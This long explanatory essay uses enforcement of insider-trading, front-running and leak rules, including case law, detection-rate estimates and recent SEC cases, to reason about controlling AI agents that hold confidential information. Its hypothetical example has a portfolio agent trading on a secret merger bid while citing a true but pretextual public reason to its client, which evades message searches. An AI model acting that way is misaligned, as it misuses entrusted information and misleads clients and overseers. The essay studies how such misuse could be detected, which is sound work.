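# What the enforcement of rules against insider trading, front-running and leaks predicts about controlling AI agents' use of information

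## What is an information-use rule, and what would one forbid an AI agent to do?

An information-use rule lets a person hold information but forbids using it for certain purposes. The best-known examples come from financial markets. A banker who advises on a merger has to know its terms, but breaks the law by buying shares based on them. A broker has to know what a client is about to buy, but may not buy it first. Lawyers, auditors and civil servants work under similar rules, but courts and economists have studied insider trading far more closely, so most of the evidence on how well such rules work comes from that research.

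Companies raise the same problem in a new form when they give confidential documents to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as search, email or a trading system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes such agents as planning, calling tools, reading data and acting on the results. An agent that does several jobs for one firm will often hold privileged information, meaning information that someone has given it for one purpose and forbidden it to use for others.

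### Access, disclosure and use

Suppose a bank has an agent draft the contract for a merger in which one company, Alder, will buy another, Birch, for $50 a share. The same agent also manages a share portfolio. Birch's shares trade at $40, and nobody outside the deal knows of the bid. The bank could restrict the agent in three ways.

An access rule would forbid the agent to open the merger file. File permissions can enforce that, and a log of opened files will show any breach. But without the file, the agent cannot draft the contract.

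A disclosure rule would let the agent read the file but forbid it to pass the contents to anyone outside the deal. Breaking such a rule is leaking. A leak usually leaves a message containing the secret or a paraphrase of it, which a reviewer can search for.

A use rule would let the agent read the file and write the contract, which has to contain the $50 price, but forbid it to let the file affect the portfolio. If the agent breaks this rule, the visible result is an order for Birch shares that looks like any other order. The agent was allowed to open the file, and it has not leaked anything.

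### What insider-trading law forbids

No federal statute in the United States bans insider trading by name. *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, by Axelrod and Engelmyer, explains that the courts built the offence out of older ideas of fraud and deceit, mostly under Rule 10b-5, a general antifraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, by Michael, Griswold and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, breaks the offence into five elements: (1) a purchase or sale of securities (2) on the basis of (3) material nonpublic information (MNPI), (4) in breach of a duty of trust or confidence and (5) with intent to deceive, which lawyers call scienter.

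Each element narrows the rule. There must be a purchase or sale, so an investor who learns good news and merely keeps his or her shares has generally done nothing unlawful. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, such as a merger still under negotiation, courts weigh both its probability and its likely size. A company's insiders may owe the duty to its shareholders (the "classical" theory), or an outsider may owe it to whoever supplied the information (the "misappropriation" theory). The misappropriation theory would cover a bank's lawyer who buys Birch shares.

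Contracts can widen the duty. Michael and colleagues point out that a confidentiality agreement may prohibit using deal information for any financial benefit, which would cover far more than trading in Birch's own shares. The wording of an employer's policy can matter too. *SEC v. Panuwat* is a case about shadow trading, which means using private information about one company to trade the shares of a related one. The judges who heard the appeal in June 2026 asked the lawyers what the employer's trading policy meant, according to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat*. Anyone writing a use rule for an agent faces the same drafting problem, because "do not trade Birch" leaves out Birch's competitors, its suppliers and options on all of them.

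Intent is the element that is difficult to apply to software. Michael and colleagues expect regulators to look for intent in the people who design, supply and supervise a model. As of July 2026, they knew of no reported case of insider trading by or through a model.

Front-running, a related practice, means trading ahead of a client's order that one knows is coming. *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions*, a rule from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, forbids a broker to place an order while it has material, non-public information about an imminent block transaction, in practice a very large trade. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-52* adds that front-running a customer's order of any size may break other rules. In insider-trading law, leaking becomes "tipping" when the recipient trades. Axelrod and Engelmyer note that the tipper is also liable if he or she broke a duty for personal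 benefit.

The main front-running rule requires only that someone have the information, and does not mention *using* it. Insider-trading law has moved towards the same position, despite considerable resistance from judges.

### Proof of use, or proof of possession?

American courts have disagreed since the 1990s about the words "on the basis of". The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Smith* (1998) is a leading authority for requiring proof that the trader used the inside information. Richard Smith was a vice-president for sales at PDA Engineering, a Californian software company. In June 1993 he sold all 51,445 of his shares, and in July he sold short another 35,000, meaning he sold shares he did not own, hoping to buy them back for less. In August the company published its sales figures and the price fell by about 38%. Smith had told a colleague in a voicemail that he would short the stock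 because he knew it was going to drop. Another employee guessed the colleague's password and recorded the message. The trial judge ruled that this was an illegal interception and excluded the recording, and the jury convicted Smith on the other evidence.

The appeals court upheld the conviction but rejected the government's argument that knowing possession of inside information was enough. The judges reasoned that a trader who has inside information but does not use it trades on equal terms with the other party and deceives nobody. Their example was an investor who plans a trade, then learns inside information, and carries out the plan anyway. They did not require proof that the information was the only reason for a trade, and accepted the trial judge's instruction to the jury that it need only be a "significant factor".

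Five years earlier the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, had leaned toward the opposite rule, the possession standard, in *United States v. Teicher* (available on Justia). The defendants had traded on takeover tips, and the trial judge had told the jury that it need not find any causal link between the tips and the trades. The appeals judges saw considerable merit in this instruction. They wrote that, unlike a loaded weapon, information "can not lay idle in the human brain". Someone who knows a secret may trade on it, alter a planned trade, go ahead with a plan that public news now gives them reason to drop, or do nothing, and an outsider cannot easily tell which of these happened. The court left the question open because it thought no reasonable jury could have found that these defendants ignored their tips, but lawyers usually cite the case for the possession standard.

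The Eleventh Circuit tried a compromise in *SEC v. Adler* (1998). It kept use as the test, but ruled that a trade made while holding the information raises a "strong inference" of use, which the trader may try to rebut. The Ninth Circuit could not adopt this approach because the US Constitution does not allow a presumption to shift the burden of proof onto a criminal defendant.

The SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1 in August 2000. The current text, eCFR's *Trading "on the basis of" material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, defines a trade as "on the basis of" inside information if the trader was aware of the information when making it. The rule's main defence protects a trade made under a contract, instruction or written plan that the trader adopted before learning the information. That arrangement must have fixed the amount, price and date, set a formula or computer program for them,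 or left the trader no later influence over the trade. Since a 2022 amendment, directors and officers must also wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first trade. A separate defence covers firms if the person who made the investment decision was unaware of the information and the firm had reasonable procedures to prevent misuse.

### Why the law drifts towards possession

The reason is mostly that use is hard to prove, because it happens in someone's head and a court has to infer it. The inference is sometimes easy. The judges in *Smith* imagined a person who has never invested before, comes into inside information, and the next day puts a large sum into options that pay off only if the price jumps. A professional who trades every day gives a jury much less to go on, and can nearly always find a respectable reason afterwards. Ross Frankel, a defendant in *Teicher*, rehearsed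 four such reasons with a colleague to give to investigators, including that his father had once owned the stock and that litigation had left it undervalued. Axelrod and Engelmyer think AI will make finding a reason even easier, because someone with a tip can ask a chatbot to analyze the company and point to its well-argued case for buying as the basis for the trade. This might work where the government has to prove use, but it does little good where possession is enough.

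The SEC also relied on the claim that a trader who is aware of inside information "inevitably makes use of the information". That seems too strong as a general truth, since the investor with the unchanged plan is a counterexample and the SEC's own defences cover him. The claim is easier to defend as an administrative rule. Commenters asked for a general defence for anyone who could show they had not used the information, but the SEC refused because this would bring back the uncertainty that the rule was meant to remove.

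Not everyone accepts the SEC's move away from requiring actual use, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the dispute. Axelrod and Engelmyer cite Eighth and Eleventh Circuit decisions that came after Rule 10b5-1 but still required actual use and did not mention the rule. Carlton Fields' *SEC Cultivates Shadow Trading Theory* reports that district courts within the Ninth Circuit disagree with one another. Horwich (2024), in *The Myriad Ways SEC Rule 10b5-1 Is Invalid*, argues that the SEC had no authority to adopt the rule. Nelson (2025) would presume use from possession but let the trader rebut the presumption. European Union law already works in roughly that way. Poelzig and Dittrich, in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, explain that EU law forbids use and presumes it from possession. They doubt that the operator of an opaque AI system could ever reconstruct a decision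 well enough to rebut the presumption.

### What "did not use it" means exactly

Computer security has a precise version of this idea called noninterference, which researchers at the laboratory SRI developed in the 1980s. One part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does can affect what the second part sees afterwards. For a rule about use, noninterference means that changing the secret would not change the decision.

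Let $x$ stand for everything the agent may properly consider when it manages the portfolio (prices, published accounts, the client's instructions), let $s$ stand for the contents of the merger file, and let $D(x, s)$ be the resulting trade. The agent has not used the file if

$$D(x, s) = D(x, s') \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every pair } s, s'.$$

The condition applies only to the portfolio. The draft contract is supposed to change with $s$.

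Suppose the agent buys shares only when it expects a gain of at least 10%. Birch trades at $40 and public accounts suggest it is worth about $41, a gain of 2.5%, so without a bid the agent buys nothing. With the $50 bid in the file, the expected gain is 25% and the agent buys 1,000 shares. Its note to the client gives improving profit margins as the reason, and anyone can verify that margins are improving. The agent has disclosed nothing, and a search of its messages for Alder, the merger or the $50 price would find no matches. Yet $D(x, \text{no bid}) = 0$ and $D(x, \text{bid}) = 1{,}000$, so the decision depended on the secret.

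Language models usually have some randomness in them, and the same agent may act differently on two identical runs. The condition then has to compare probabilities: for every possible trade $d$,

$$P(D = d \mid x, s) = P(D = d \mid x, s').$$

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) defines "decision noninterference" in this form. The paper applies it to irrelevant details of a test run, such as the order in which an agent sees its tools, but the mathematics is the same if a secret replaces those details. The paper also stresses that no single run can show a violation. If the agent buys Birch in 5 runs out of 100 with no bid in the file and in 60 out of 100 with one, it is using the file, but it might have made any particular purchase without the bid. An investigator has to compare runs, which is possible with software but was not possible with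 Richard Smith.

Noninterference differs from both legal tests. The table covers cases where the agent is treated as a human trader and the other elements of the offence are present.

| What the agent does after reading the merger file | Proof of use (*Smith*) | Awareness (Rule 10b5-1) | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys Birch because of the bid | Breach | Breach | Fails |
| Buys Birch exactly as it would have done without the file | No breach | Breach | Holds |
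| Cancels a planned sale of Birch because of the bid | No breach, as there is no trade | No breach, as there is no trade | Fails |
| Buys Birch under a fixed plan that it adopted before reading the file | No breach | No breach, if the plan meets the conditions | Holds |

The second row slightly oversimplifies. A jury might find that the bid was a "significant factor" in a purchase the agent would have made anyway, and a noninterference test would miss that. The third row matters more in practice, because whoever writes a rule for an agent has to decide whether profitable inaction counts as misuse, a question that insider-trading law mostly does not address.

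### Where an agent holds information

The awareness test is based on what a trader knew at the time of the trade. What an AI agent knows depends on which of four main places the information is stored in.

Information reaches a model's decision most directly through the context, the text available to the model when it decides, which includes its instructions, any documents it has opened and the record of its earlier steps. Garby and colleagues model each response as a sample that depends on the whole conversation so far. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, likewise relies on the fact that a model reads its input as one sequence, even when the application describes some parts as trusted and others as untrusted. So a merger file in the context feeds into the computation behind every later word, including the words of a share order. This is the closest software parallel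 to the Second Circuit's remark about the brain, but it doesn't show that the file changed the trade, because the file can shift the model's probabilities slightly and leave the trade the same.

Stored memory consists of notes that an agent saves in one session and reloads in another. The agent might close the merger file on Monday and load its own summary of it on Thursday. The agent may also have access to files it has not opened. It is not aware of their contents, but one search can change that. Michael and colleagues warn that an agent working on one deal may retrieve confidential material about another from a shared knowledge base.

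The last place is the model's trained weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any text. If a bank trains a model on its old deal files, traces of them may affect every later run, even though there is no document to withhold and the agent never opens the files. This makes the awareness test hard to apply.

It is easier to apply to the context. Poelzig and Dittrich would attribute knowledge to the operator of an AI system whenever the system processes inside information as input, and an operator who keeps a copy of the context can check whether it did. This would severely restrict the agent with two jobs. Once it has opened the merger file, it may not trade Birch, even for good reasons based on public information, unless a plan made before then dictates the trade. A bank that wants both jobs done would have to give the portfolio to a second agent that has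 never seen the file.

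## How much insider trading goes undetected?

Court records show only the violations that prosecutors found and thought they could prove. The SEC brings about 50 insider-trading cases a year. The true number of violations must be higher, but officials have disagreed widely about how much higher. In 1986 John Shad, then the SEC's chairman, suggested that securities fraud made up a fraction of 1% of all transactions. Preet Bharara, the federal prosecutor behind a later run of cases against New York hedge funds, called insider trading "rampant". Patel and Putniņš (2021) tried to estimate the true number in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*

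Estimating how much insider trading goes undetected requires separating the violation rate from the detection rate. The violation rate is the share of occasions on which someone breaks the rule, detected or not. The detection rate, as economists use the term here, is the share of violations that the authorities both find and prosecute. The number of prosecutions depends on both rates. If the SEC brings twice as many cases this year as last, insiders may have broken the rule more often, or the authorities may have caught and prosecuted a larger share of violations.

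Prosecuted cases also give a distorted picture of how insiders trade. Suppose investigators mainly look into mergers where the target's share price rose sharply just before the announcement. In the cases they bring, insider trading will seem to push prices up, even if most insiders trade without moving the price. A detector built from past cases will have the same distortion.

### Why the usual correction fails

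The standard statistical correction for samples that are not random, named after the economist James Heckman, does not work for insider trading, because nobody has a list of the insiders who were not caught. In a wage survey, the researcher knows who did not reply, and can model the decision to reply, using age or schooling for instance, and then adjust the wage figures. But when a merger leads to no prosecution, the researcher cannot tell from the data whether no insider traded or an insider traded and escaped.

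Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, explain a way round this with an invented population of 100 people. Half have a high IQ and half a low one, and each half contains ten market manipulators, so the true violation rate is 20%. Regulators catch nine of the ten low-IQ manipulators but only one of the ten high-IQ ones. Someone who counted prosecutions would wrongly conclude that 10% of people manipulate markets and that people with a low IQ are nine times as likely to do it as those with a high IQ.

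Now suppose that manipulators are more risk-tolerant than other people, and that risk tolerance doesn't affect whether they get caught. The low-IQ half contains ten risk-tolerant people, and regulators have prosecuted nine of them, which suggests that about 90% of risk-tolerant people are manipulators. The high-IQ half also contains ten risk-tolerant people, so it should contain about nine manipulators, although regulators caught only one. The new estimated total is 18 out of 100, much closer to the truth.

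The method works well here because regulators caught nearly everyone in one of the groups. If they had caught only five of the ten low-IQ manipulators, the same reasoning would give an estimate of five manipulators in each half and an overall rate of 10%, half the true rate.

### How detection-controlled estimation works

The full statistical version is called detection-controlled estimation. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed it around 1990 and applied it to tax evasion and to safety violations at nuclear power plants. Patel and Putniņš use two equations for each company announcement $i$. One gives the probability $V_i$ that someone traded illegally before the announcement. The other gives the probability $D_i$ that, if someone did, the authorities found and prosecuted it:

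$$V_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_1 x_{1i}}}, \qquad D_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_2 x_{2i}}}$$

Here $x_{1i}$ stands for features of the announcement that might tempt an insider, $x_{2i}$ for features that might help an investigator, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for the weights the researchers want to estimate. The logistic curve keeps each probability between 0 and 1.

A prosecution requires both a violation and its detection, so its probability is $V_i D_i$. (The model assumes that prosecutors never charge an innocent trader.) The probability of no prosecution is $1 - V_i D_i$, which combines the clean announcements, $1 - V_i$, with the missed violations, $V_i(1 - D_i)$. A computer then searches for the weights that make the actual pattern of prosecutions most likely, by maximizing

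$$\log L = \sum_{\text{prosecuted}} \log (V_i D_i) + \sum_{\text{not prosecuted}} \log (1 - V_i D_i).$$

Only the product $V_i D_i$ appears in this formula, so the researchers have to estimate both equations together. The average product alone does little to narrow down the rates of violation and detection. In the study, 5.44% of mergers led to a prosecution, which could mean a violation rate of 11% with half the violations caught, or a violation rate of 54% with a tenth of them caught.

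The paper uses instruments, which are variables that should affect one equation and not the other, to separate these possibilities. The instruments for trading include the shares' liquidity, because insiders should prefer shares they can trade in quantity without moving the price much, and the size of the price jump the announcement will cause, because a larger jump should tempt them with more profit. The instruments for detection are mostly things an insider cannot know when deciding to trade, such as how unusual the price and volume will look by the day before the announcement, and how many prosecutions the authorities will bring over the following year. Enforcement budgets also enter only the detection equation, on the assumption that insiders pay little attention to them. Company size, stock exchange and industry appear in both equations.

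### One merger in five

Patel and Putniņš collected by hand the insider-trading cases that the SEC and the Department of Justice filed from 2000 to 2017. They used 453 cases concerning announcements made between 1996 and 2016, of which 365 involved mergers and acquisitions and 88 involved quarterly earnings. These two kinds of news account for about 70% of prosecutions. They compared these cases with the other merger and earnings announcements of US-listed companies, and re-estimated the model on 1,000 random samples to get confidence intervals. The last two rows of the table are ratios calculated from their figures.

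| | Mergers | Earnings announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements | 6,712 | 162,677 |
| Prosecuted | 365 (5.44%) | 88 (0.05%) |
| Estimated violation rate (95% interval) | 19.76% (16.17–22.84%) | 5.07% (3.12–8.90%) |
| Estimated detection rate (95% interval) | 13.75% (12.02–15.78%) | 14.26% (11.10–16.63%) |
| Violations per prosecution, using the estimated detection rate | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Violations per prosecution, using the actual number of prosecutions | 3.6 | 94 |

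These estimates imply that insider trading occurs before about 198 of every 1,000 mergers and is prosecuted in about 27, or roughly seven violations for each one prosecuted. The paper's headline figure is lower, with insider trading "at least four times" as common as prosecutions, because it uses the actual share of mergers that led to a prosecution. That share is 54 in 1,000, twice what the estimates imply. Dividing 198 by 54 gives about 3.7, which is rounded up to four in the paper.

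The model predicts too few merger prosecutions. Averaging over individual deals, the authors calculate a predicted rate of 3–4%, which they regard as close to the actual 5.44%. If the violation rate of 19.76% is right, the authorities prosecuted over a quarter of violations (5.44 divided by 19.76), not a seventh.

The earnings figures are much harder to reconcile. A violation rate of 5.07% means about 8,250 violations, and a detection rate of 14.26% would lead to nearly 1,200 prosecutions, but there were only 88. The paper calls the predicted and actual rates close because both are below 1%, but one is about 13 times the other. Both estimates could be right only if insiders nearly always traded where they had almost no chance of being caught. The paper's results give little evidence of that, since larger companies have both more violations and more detection. The sampling may be the cause.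 Prosecuted cases make up 10% of each random sample but only 0.05% of real earnings announcements, and oversampling them that much inflates the estimates unless the analysis corrects for it. Because of this mismatch, the merger estimate deserves more weight.

### What raises each rate

Insiders trade more before mergers when the shares are more liquid and when the information is worth more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the announcement-day price jump raises the probability of a violation by about 80% of its average level. The same increase in turnover, a measure of liquidity, raises it by about 12%. Insider trading is more common when the target is smaller. It also appears more common in deals with more advisers, who can all leak, but that result is not statistically significant. It is less common in deals with several bidders or earlier rumours, perhaps because insiders expect investigators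 to be watching.

The authorities are more likely to catch insider trading that precedes a merger when price and volume look unusual the day before the announcement, when the target is large, and when enforcement budgets are high. *Illegal insider trading* (Cline and Posylnaya, 2019), which also modelled commission and detection together, found that the SEC's budget, its past indictments and the party affiliation of its members all affect prosecution. The detection rate therefore depends partly on how much a government spends and whom it chooses to charge, as well as on how well insiders hide.

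In 2010 the SEC began paying whistleblowers for tips, and Patel and Putniņš conclude that the programme both increased detection and deterred insiders. The estimated detection rate roughly tripled for earnings announcements, but for mergers the estimated effect is negative in all three versions of the model, though at best weakly significant. The evidence of deterrence is more consistent. The violation rate for mergers fell from 26.63% in 2010 to 21.12% in 2016, and the rate for earnings announcements fell from over 10% to below 5%.

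Even so, the model compares only the years before and after the programme began, and other things changed at about the same time. Breslow (2014) reported in *Study*, an article for the US broadcaster PBS, that federal prosecutors in New York had won 81 convictions or guilty pleas in the hedge-fund industry since 2009. Those cases may have deterred insiders at least as much as the new rewards did.

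Estimated detection also rose over the period, so the averages of about 14% hide a lot of change. For mergers, the rate climbed from about 5% in 1996 to 30% in 2007, then dropped to about 10% during the financial crisis. For earnings, it was below 3% until 2002 and about 15% from 2003 to 2009. The paper's introduction gives a later earnings rate of up to 30% in 2016, while its results section gives about 35% for 2010–2016. The yearly rates come from applying one set of weights to each year's budgets, trading volumes and other inputs, not from re-estimating the model each year. The trend therefore partly restates the growth in enforcement budgets, which rose from $30,000 to $150,000 per listed company between 1996 and 2007.

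### Suspicious options trading

Another approach is to look for unusual trading, whether or not anyone was prosecuted. *Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements* (Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam, 2017) examined 1,859 US takeovers between 1996 and 2012, focusing on call options. These give the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so they become much more valuable if a takeover bid pushes the price up. For each target, the paper estimated normal options volume from an earlier two-month period, allowing for market conditions, and compared it with volume in the 30 days before the announcement. Call option volume was abnormally high in 467 deals, about 25%.

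They then looked for innocent explanations. News or rumours had appeared before 40 of the 467 deals, an activist investor had disclosed a large stake before 17, and some of the rest had unusual trading in the shares themselves, which options traders might have noticed and followed. They found no public explanation for the remaining 236 deals, 13% of the whole sample. The SEC had gone to court over 24 of these, and over 43 of the original 467.

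The weakness of this method is that rumour and good guesswork produce the same trades as a leak. An analyst can legally work out that a company is about to receive a bid, and that reasoning will not appear in a news database. The paper says it cannot draw a precise line between informed legal trading and illegal trading. The same test also found abnormal volume in 13–14% of similar companies that were not takeover targets. Roughly half of the 25% therefore looks like background noise, but noise does not explain all of the trading before takeovers, because the targets had far more excess trading on average (about 11,000 call contracts, against 1,000).

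The court cases are another reason for doubt. The SEC litigated 154 of the 1,859 deals. It litigated 9.2% of the deals with abnormal options volume and 8.0% of those without it, so abnormal volume hardly predicts litigation. Ninety of the 154 deals involved illegal options trades. The test can have flagged at most 43 of those, so it missed over half of the options cases that the SEC is known to have found. Many illegal trades are probably too small to show up in total volume.

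Patel and Putniņš used very different methods from Augustin and colleagues but reached fairly similar figures for mergers. This somewhat supports the view that illegal trading precedes a substantial minority of deals, but it does not establish that the share is 20%.

Augustin and colleagues also report that, in the cases that reached court, the average illegal profit was $1.08 million and the average fine, including repayment of the profit, was $1.89 million. An insider who worried only about fines would therefore expect to profit unless the chance of detection exceeded about 57%, which is far above any of the estimates. This helps explain why insiders take the risk. However, prison and a ruined career change the calculation, and cases that reach court may be larger than typical ones.

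### How well does the merger estimate hold up?

As the first of two checks on their results, Patel and Putniņš compared their yearly violation rates with the number of informal inquiries, in which the authorities suspected insider trading but did not prosecute. They call the correlations of 0.30 for mergers and 0.31 for earnings strong, but with only 21 years of data, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

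The second check split the announcements into those with a high and a low estimated probability of insider trading, and compared trading over the five days beforehand. For earnings, the high-probability group had more abnormal volume, as the authors expected. For mergers, contrary to their expectation, the high-probability group had smaller price rises (2.79% against 4.59%) and less abnormal volume (about $9 million against $47 million). The authors point out that the model picks out smaller targets, which could explain the lower dollar volume. It explains the smaller price rise less convincingly, because it usually takes less buying to move a small company's share price.

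The estimate changes little when the list of variables changes. Dropping instruments one at a time left the average violation rate for mergers at about 21%. Alternative definitions gave a rate of about 19%, but with considerably wider 95% intervals of 9–23% for violations and 12–35% for detection.

These tests do not settle whether the instruments are valid, and there are reasons to doubt some of them. In the model, liquidity affects the decision to trade but has no direct effect on detection. Yet the paper's own explanation for why insiders like liquid shares is that they can hide their trades there. The same assumption is made about the price jump on the announcement, but Augustin and colleagues found that the SEC was more likely to go to court over targets whose prices jumped a lot. That could equally reflect more insider trading before those deals or more attention from the SEC.

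Unusual volume before the announcement poses the opposite problem. Insiders cannot know it in advance, but their own buying helps create it. Violations are therefore both more common and more often detected when volume is unusual, but the model attributes the whole effect to detection. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš faced the same difficulty in their work on market manipulation. They got similar results when they added abnormal returns to the violation equation, which is somewhat reassuring.

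There is also a mathematical problem that better instruments would not solve. If every $V_i$ doubles and every $D_i$ halves, each product $V_i D_i$ stays the same, and so does the fit to the data (provided no probability goes above 1). Instruments can therefore help identify which deals have more insider trading than others, but not, by themselves, how much there is overall. The model can estimate the overall level only because it assumes a logistic curve, and twice a logistic curve is not another logistic curve. The 20% estimate therefore depends partly on the choice of curve, and all the robustness tests use the same curve.

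Finally, the estimate counts announcements, so a merger on which four people traded illegally is one violation, and prosecuting any one of them makes it a detected violation. Augustin and colleagues found an average of four defendants per case, so violations involving several people are common. The share of illegal traders who get caught may well be lower than the share of mergers on which illegal trading is detected.

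The detection rate also counts a violation as undetected whether nobody noticed it or investigators suspected it but could not prove enough to prosecute. From 2003 the authorities opened between 776 and 980 informal inquiries a year and brought about 50 prosecutions, so unproven suspicions must be common, and the share of violations that somebody notices could be far higher than 14%. The distinction matters for AI agents because a company that suspects its own agent can restrict it or shut it down without convincing a jury.

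### Other offences and later years

The same method gives a very different answer for closing-price manipulation, a different offence in which someone trades heavily in the last minutes of the day to move a share's closing price. A fund manager might do this at the end of a quarter, when closing prices determine the fund's reported performance. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimated that about 1% of closing prices on four US and Canadian exchanges were manipulated, and that for each instance prosecuted, another 308 to 326 were not. This is the source of the often-repeated figure that the authorities catch one case in 300. The estimate rests on 184 instances from only eight legal cases and counts each share on each day as a separate instance, so it is not directly comparable with the figures for mergers.

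Still, the gap is very large, and part of it is probably real. A merger announcement gives investigators a date, a company and a list of people who knew, which is much more to start from than a slightly raised closing price. Misuse of information by an AI agent could resemble either case. If an agent buys shares before a takeover, the announcement will later prompt someone to check, but there may never be an announcement if it uses one client's secret to get a better deal for another.

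Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of violation and detection rates for the years after 2016, in the United States or elsewhere. The closest substitutes are indicators from the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Its *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26* reports that 41.1% of UK takeovers in 2025 followed an abnormal price rise in the two days before the announcement. Abnormal trading volume preceded only 8.1% of a wider set of price-sensitive announcements (154 of 1,898). The FCA warns that journalists and analysts sometimes guess takeover targets correctly. They also hear about deals in advance, and City AM's *FCA ‘concerned’ over number of takeovers leaked to press* reports that the media had covered 42 of 110 deals involving London-listed companies before the official announcement.

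The FCA changed its method in November 2024 in a way that produces higher figures, so the 41.1% is not evidence of a surge in insider trading. The FCA said in *A revision of our market cleanliness statistic methodology* that it had not seen an increase in market abuse. Under the old method, the figure fell from about 30% to 15% between 2010 and 2013, while enforcement was increasing.

A 2026 study by Hans Hvide and Kasper Meisner Nielsen, summarized in Alpha Architect's *Insider trading by executives below the top*, examined the trading profits of executives who are senior enough to know company secrets but rank below the top. When these executives bought their own company's shares, they beat the market by roughly 0.7 to 1% over one month and about 2.5% over six months. These returns suggest that some of them used inside information, but don't show how many did.

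## How are insider trading, front-running and leaks caught, and how do violators adapt?

Most insider-trading investigations begin with a suspicious trade or a tip from someone who knows the trader. Investigators then have to connect the trader to the secret and prove that connection in court. A violator can escape at any of these stages, and people who fear getting caught change how they trade.

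### From a suspicious trade to a suspect

The traditional method starts from a public event, such as a merger announcement. Surveillance staff check the preceding days for unusual prices or volumes in the target's shares. If they find any, regulators demand the brokers' records to find out who was trading (Wilson, MacKay and colleagues, 2026, *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?*). FINRA may then list those traders and ask people who knew about the deal whether they recognize any of the names.

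The law firm Willkie (2026) describes a case in which FINRA made such a list of people it suspected of trading on confidential information from an investment advisory firm. Ahuja, an employee of the advisory firm, said he did not recognize a relative's name on the list. The SEC alleged that this was false and that he had made about $65,000 from trades on at least four occasions in 2022 and 2023. He settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The method depends heavily on honest answers, although a false answer can itself become evidence.

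Investigators can also start from a trader who is right too often. On November 12, 2026, the SEC charged Chetram Balli, who processed documents for a global law firm in New York. AiSeek's *SEC charges Chetram Balli with insider trading* (2026), a summary of the SEC's announcement, reports that Balli allegedly traded on news of clients' mergers at least eight times between May 2025 and October 2026. He allegedly made about $55,000, or roughly $7,000 a trade. Trades that earn so little seldom noticeably change a share's price or trading volume. The SEC's Market Abuse Unit found the pattern in the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of US share and options orders. Balli also faces a criminal charge, and no court has ruled on either case.

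Small trades like these probably become visible through repetition. Suppose a law firm advises on one takeover in ten. An investor who happens to buy shares before two takeovers has a 1 in 100 chance that the firm advised on both, so among 10,000 such investors about 100 will look suspicious by luck alone. With eight takeovers the chance falls to $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million. The real odds are less extreme, because an investor who specializes in one industry will keep coming across the same law firms. Still, investigators can get a short list of suspects from eight trades but not from one or two.

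A second case from November 2026 involved an employee of a filing agent, a firm that submits companies' documents to the SEC's public database. According to InvestmentNews' *Court bars EDGAR filing agent employee after insider trading guilty plea* (2026), he read the documents before publication and traded on them with a partner from about January to June 2025. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy that October. On November 9, 2026, a judge barred him from further violations and ordered him to give up $500,619, an amount the criminal court's orders had already covered.

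Neither man was a banker or a lawyer. Support staff can see many companies' secrets at once, while a dealmaker may see only a few. InvestmentNews notes that firms like filing agents and printers sometimes have less oversight than banks. An AI agent that a company uses to process documents for many clients would be in much the same position.

### Connecting the trader to the source

Matching names works poorly when a secret passes through several people. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) charged 21 people over an alleged decade-long scheme that used information from several global law firms. It accuses Nicolo Nourafchan, a mergers lawyer, of organizing the scheme with a partner. In one branch, information allegedly passed from him to his brother, then to a hair stylist, then to the stylist's friend, according to the legal blog Securities Lawyer 101 (2026). A law firm employee who saw the friend's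 name on a list would have had no reason to recognize it.

The participants also allegedly used code words, such as "flights" for deal announcements. A search of their messages for company names or the word "merger" would have missed those conversations. Records of who opened which documents may offer better evidence. Bar and Bench's *US securities market regulator sues M&A lawyers over insider trading allegations* reports that, according to the complaint, Nourafchan opened confidential documents on deals he was not working on. A firm can detect this by comparing its access records with its staffing lists, without reading messages and before anyone has traded. This comparison would not catch a lawyer who leaked only deals he was assigned to.

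### Tips and the SEC's caseload

Tips can reveal things missing from trading data, such as a conversation or a motive. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, it awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, up from $60 million to 48 people the year before, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). These awards cover every kind of securities violation, and a few big cases can dominate a year's total, so the totals are a poor measure of how many insider traders the programme catches.

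The $1 million threshold also leaves out small cases. A court can order an insider trader to repay the profit and pay a penalty of up to three times the profit. For a profit of $55,000, the total is at most $220,000, too little for a reward. An insider who trades alone and tells nobody also has no accomplice who could report the trades.

The SEC filed 583 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, a fall of 40% in two years. Of the 348, the SEC (2026) counted 235 as standalone actions. The other 113 were follow-on proceedings, which seek to bar or suspend people from parts of the securities industry after a conviction or court order. The totals include everything from fraudulent share offerings to misleading filings by investment advisers, so they do not show whether insider-trading enforcement also fell. The SEC's leaders say they do not judge the enforcement programme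 by the number of cases. WilmerHale's lawyers expect a new SEC office for AI to find anomalies earlier, which could make up for some of the decline.

### What the Consolidated Audit Trail records

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records every order, cancellation and completed trade in US shares and options. It covers more than 100 million investors, according to Wilson and colleagues. An investigator can use it to follow one account across many companies and brokers, which would be slow if each broker had to hand over its records separately.

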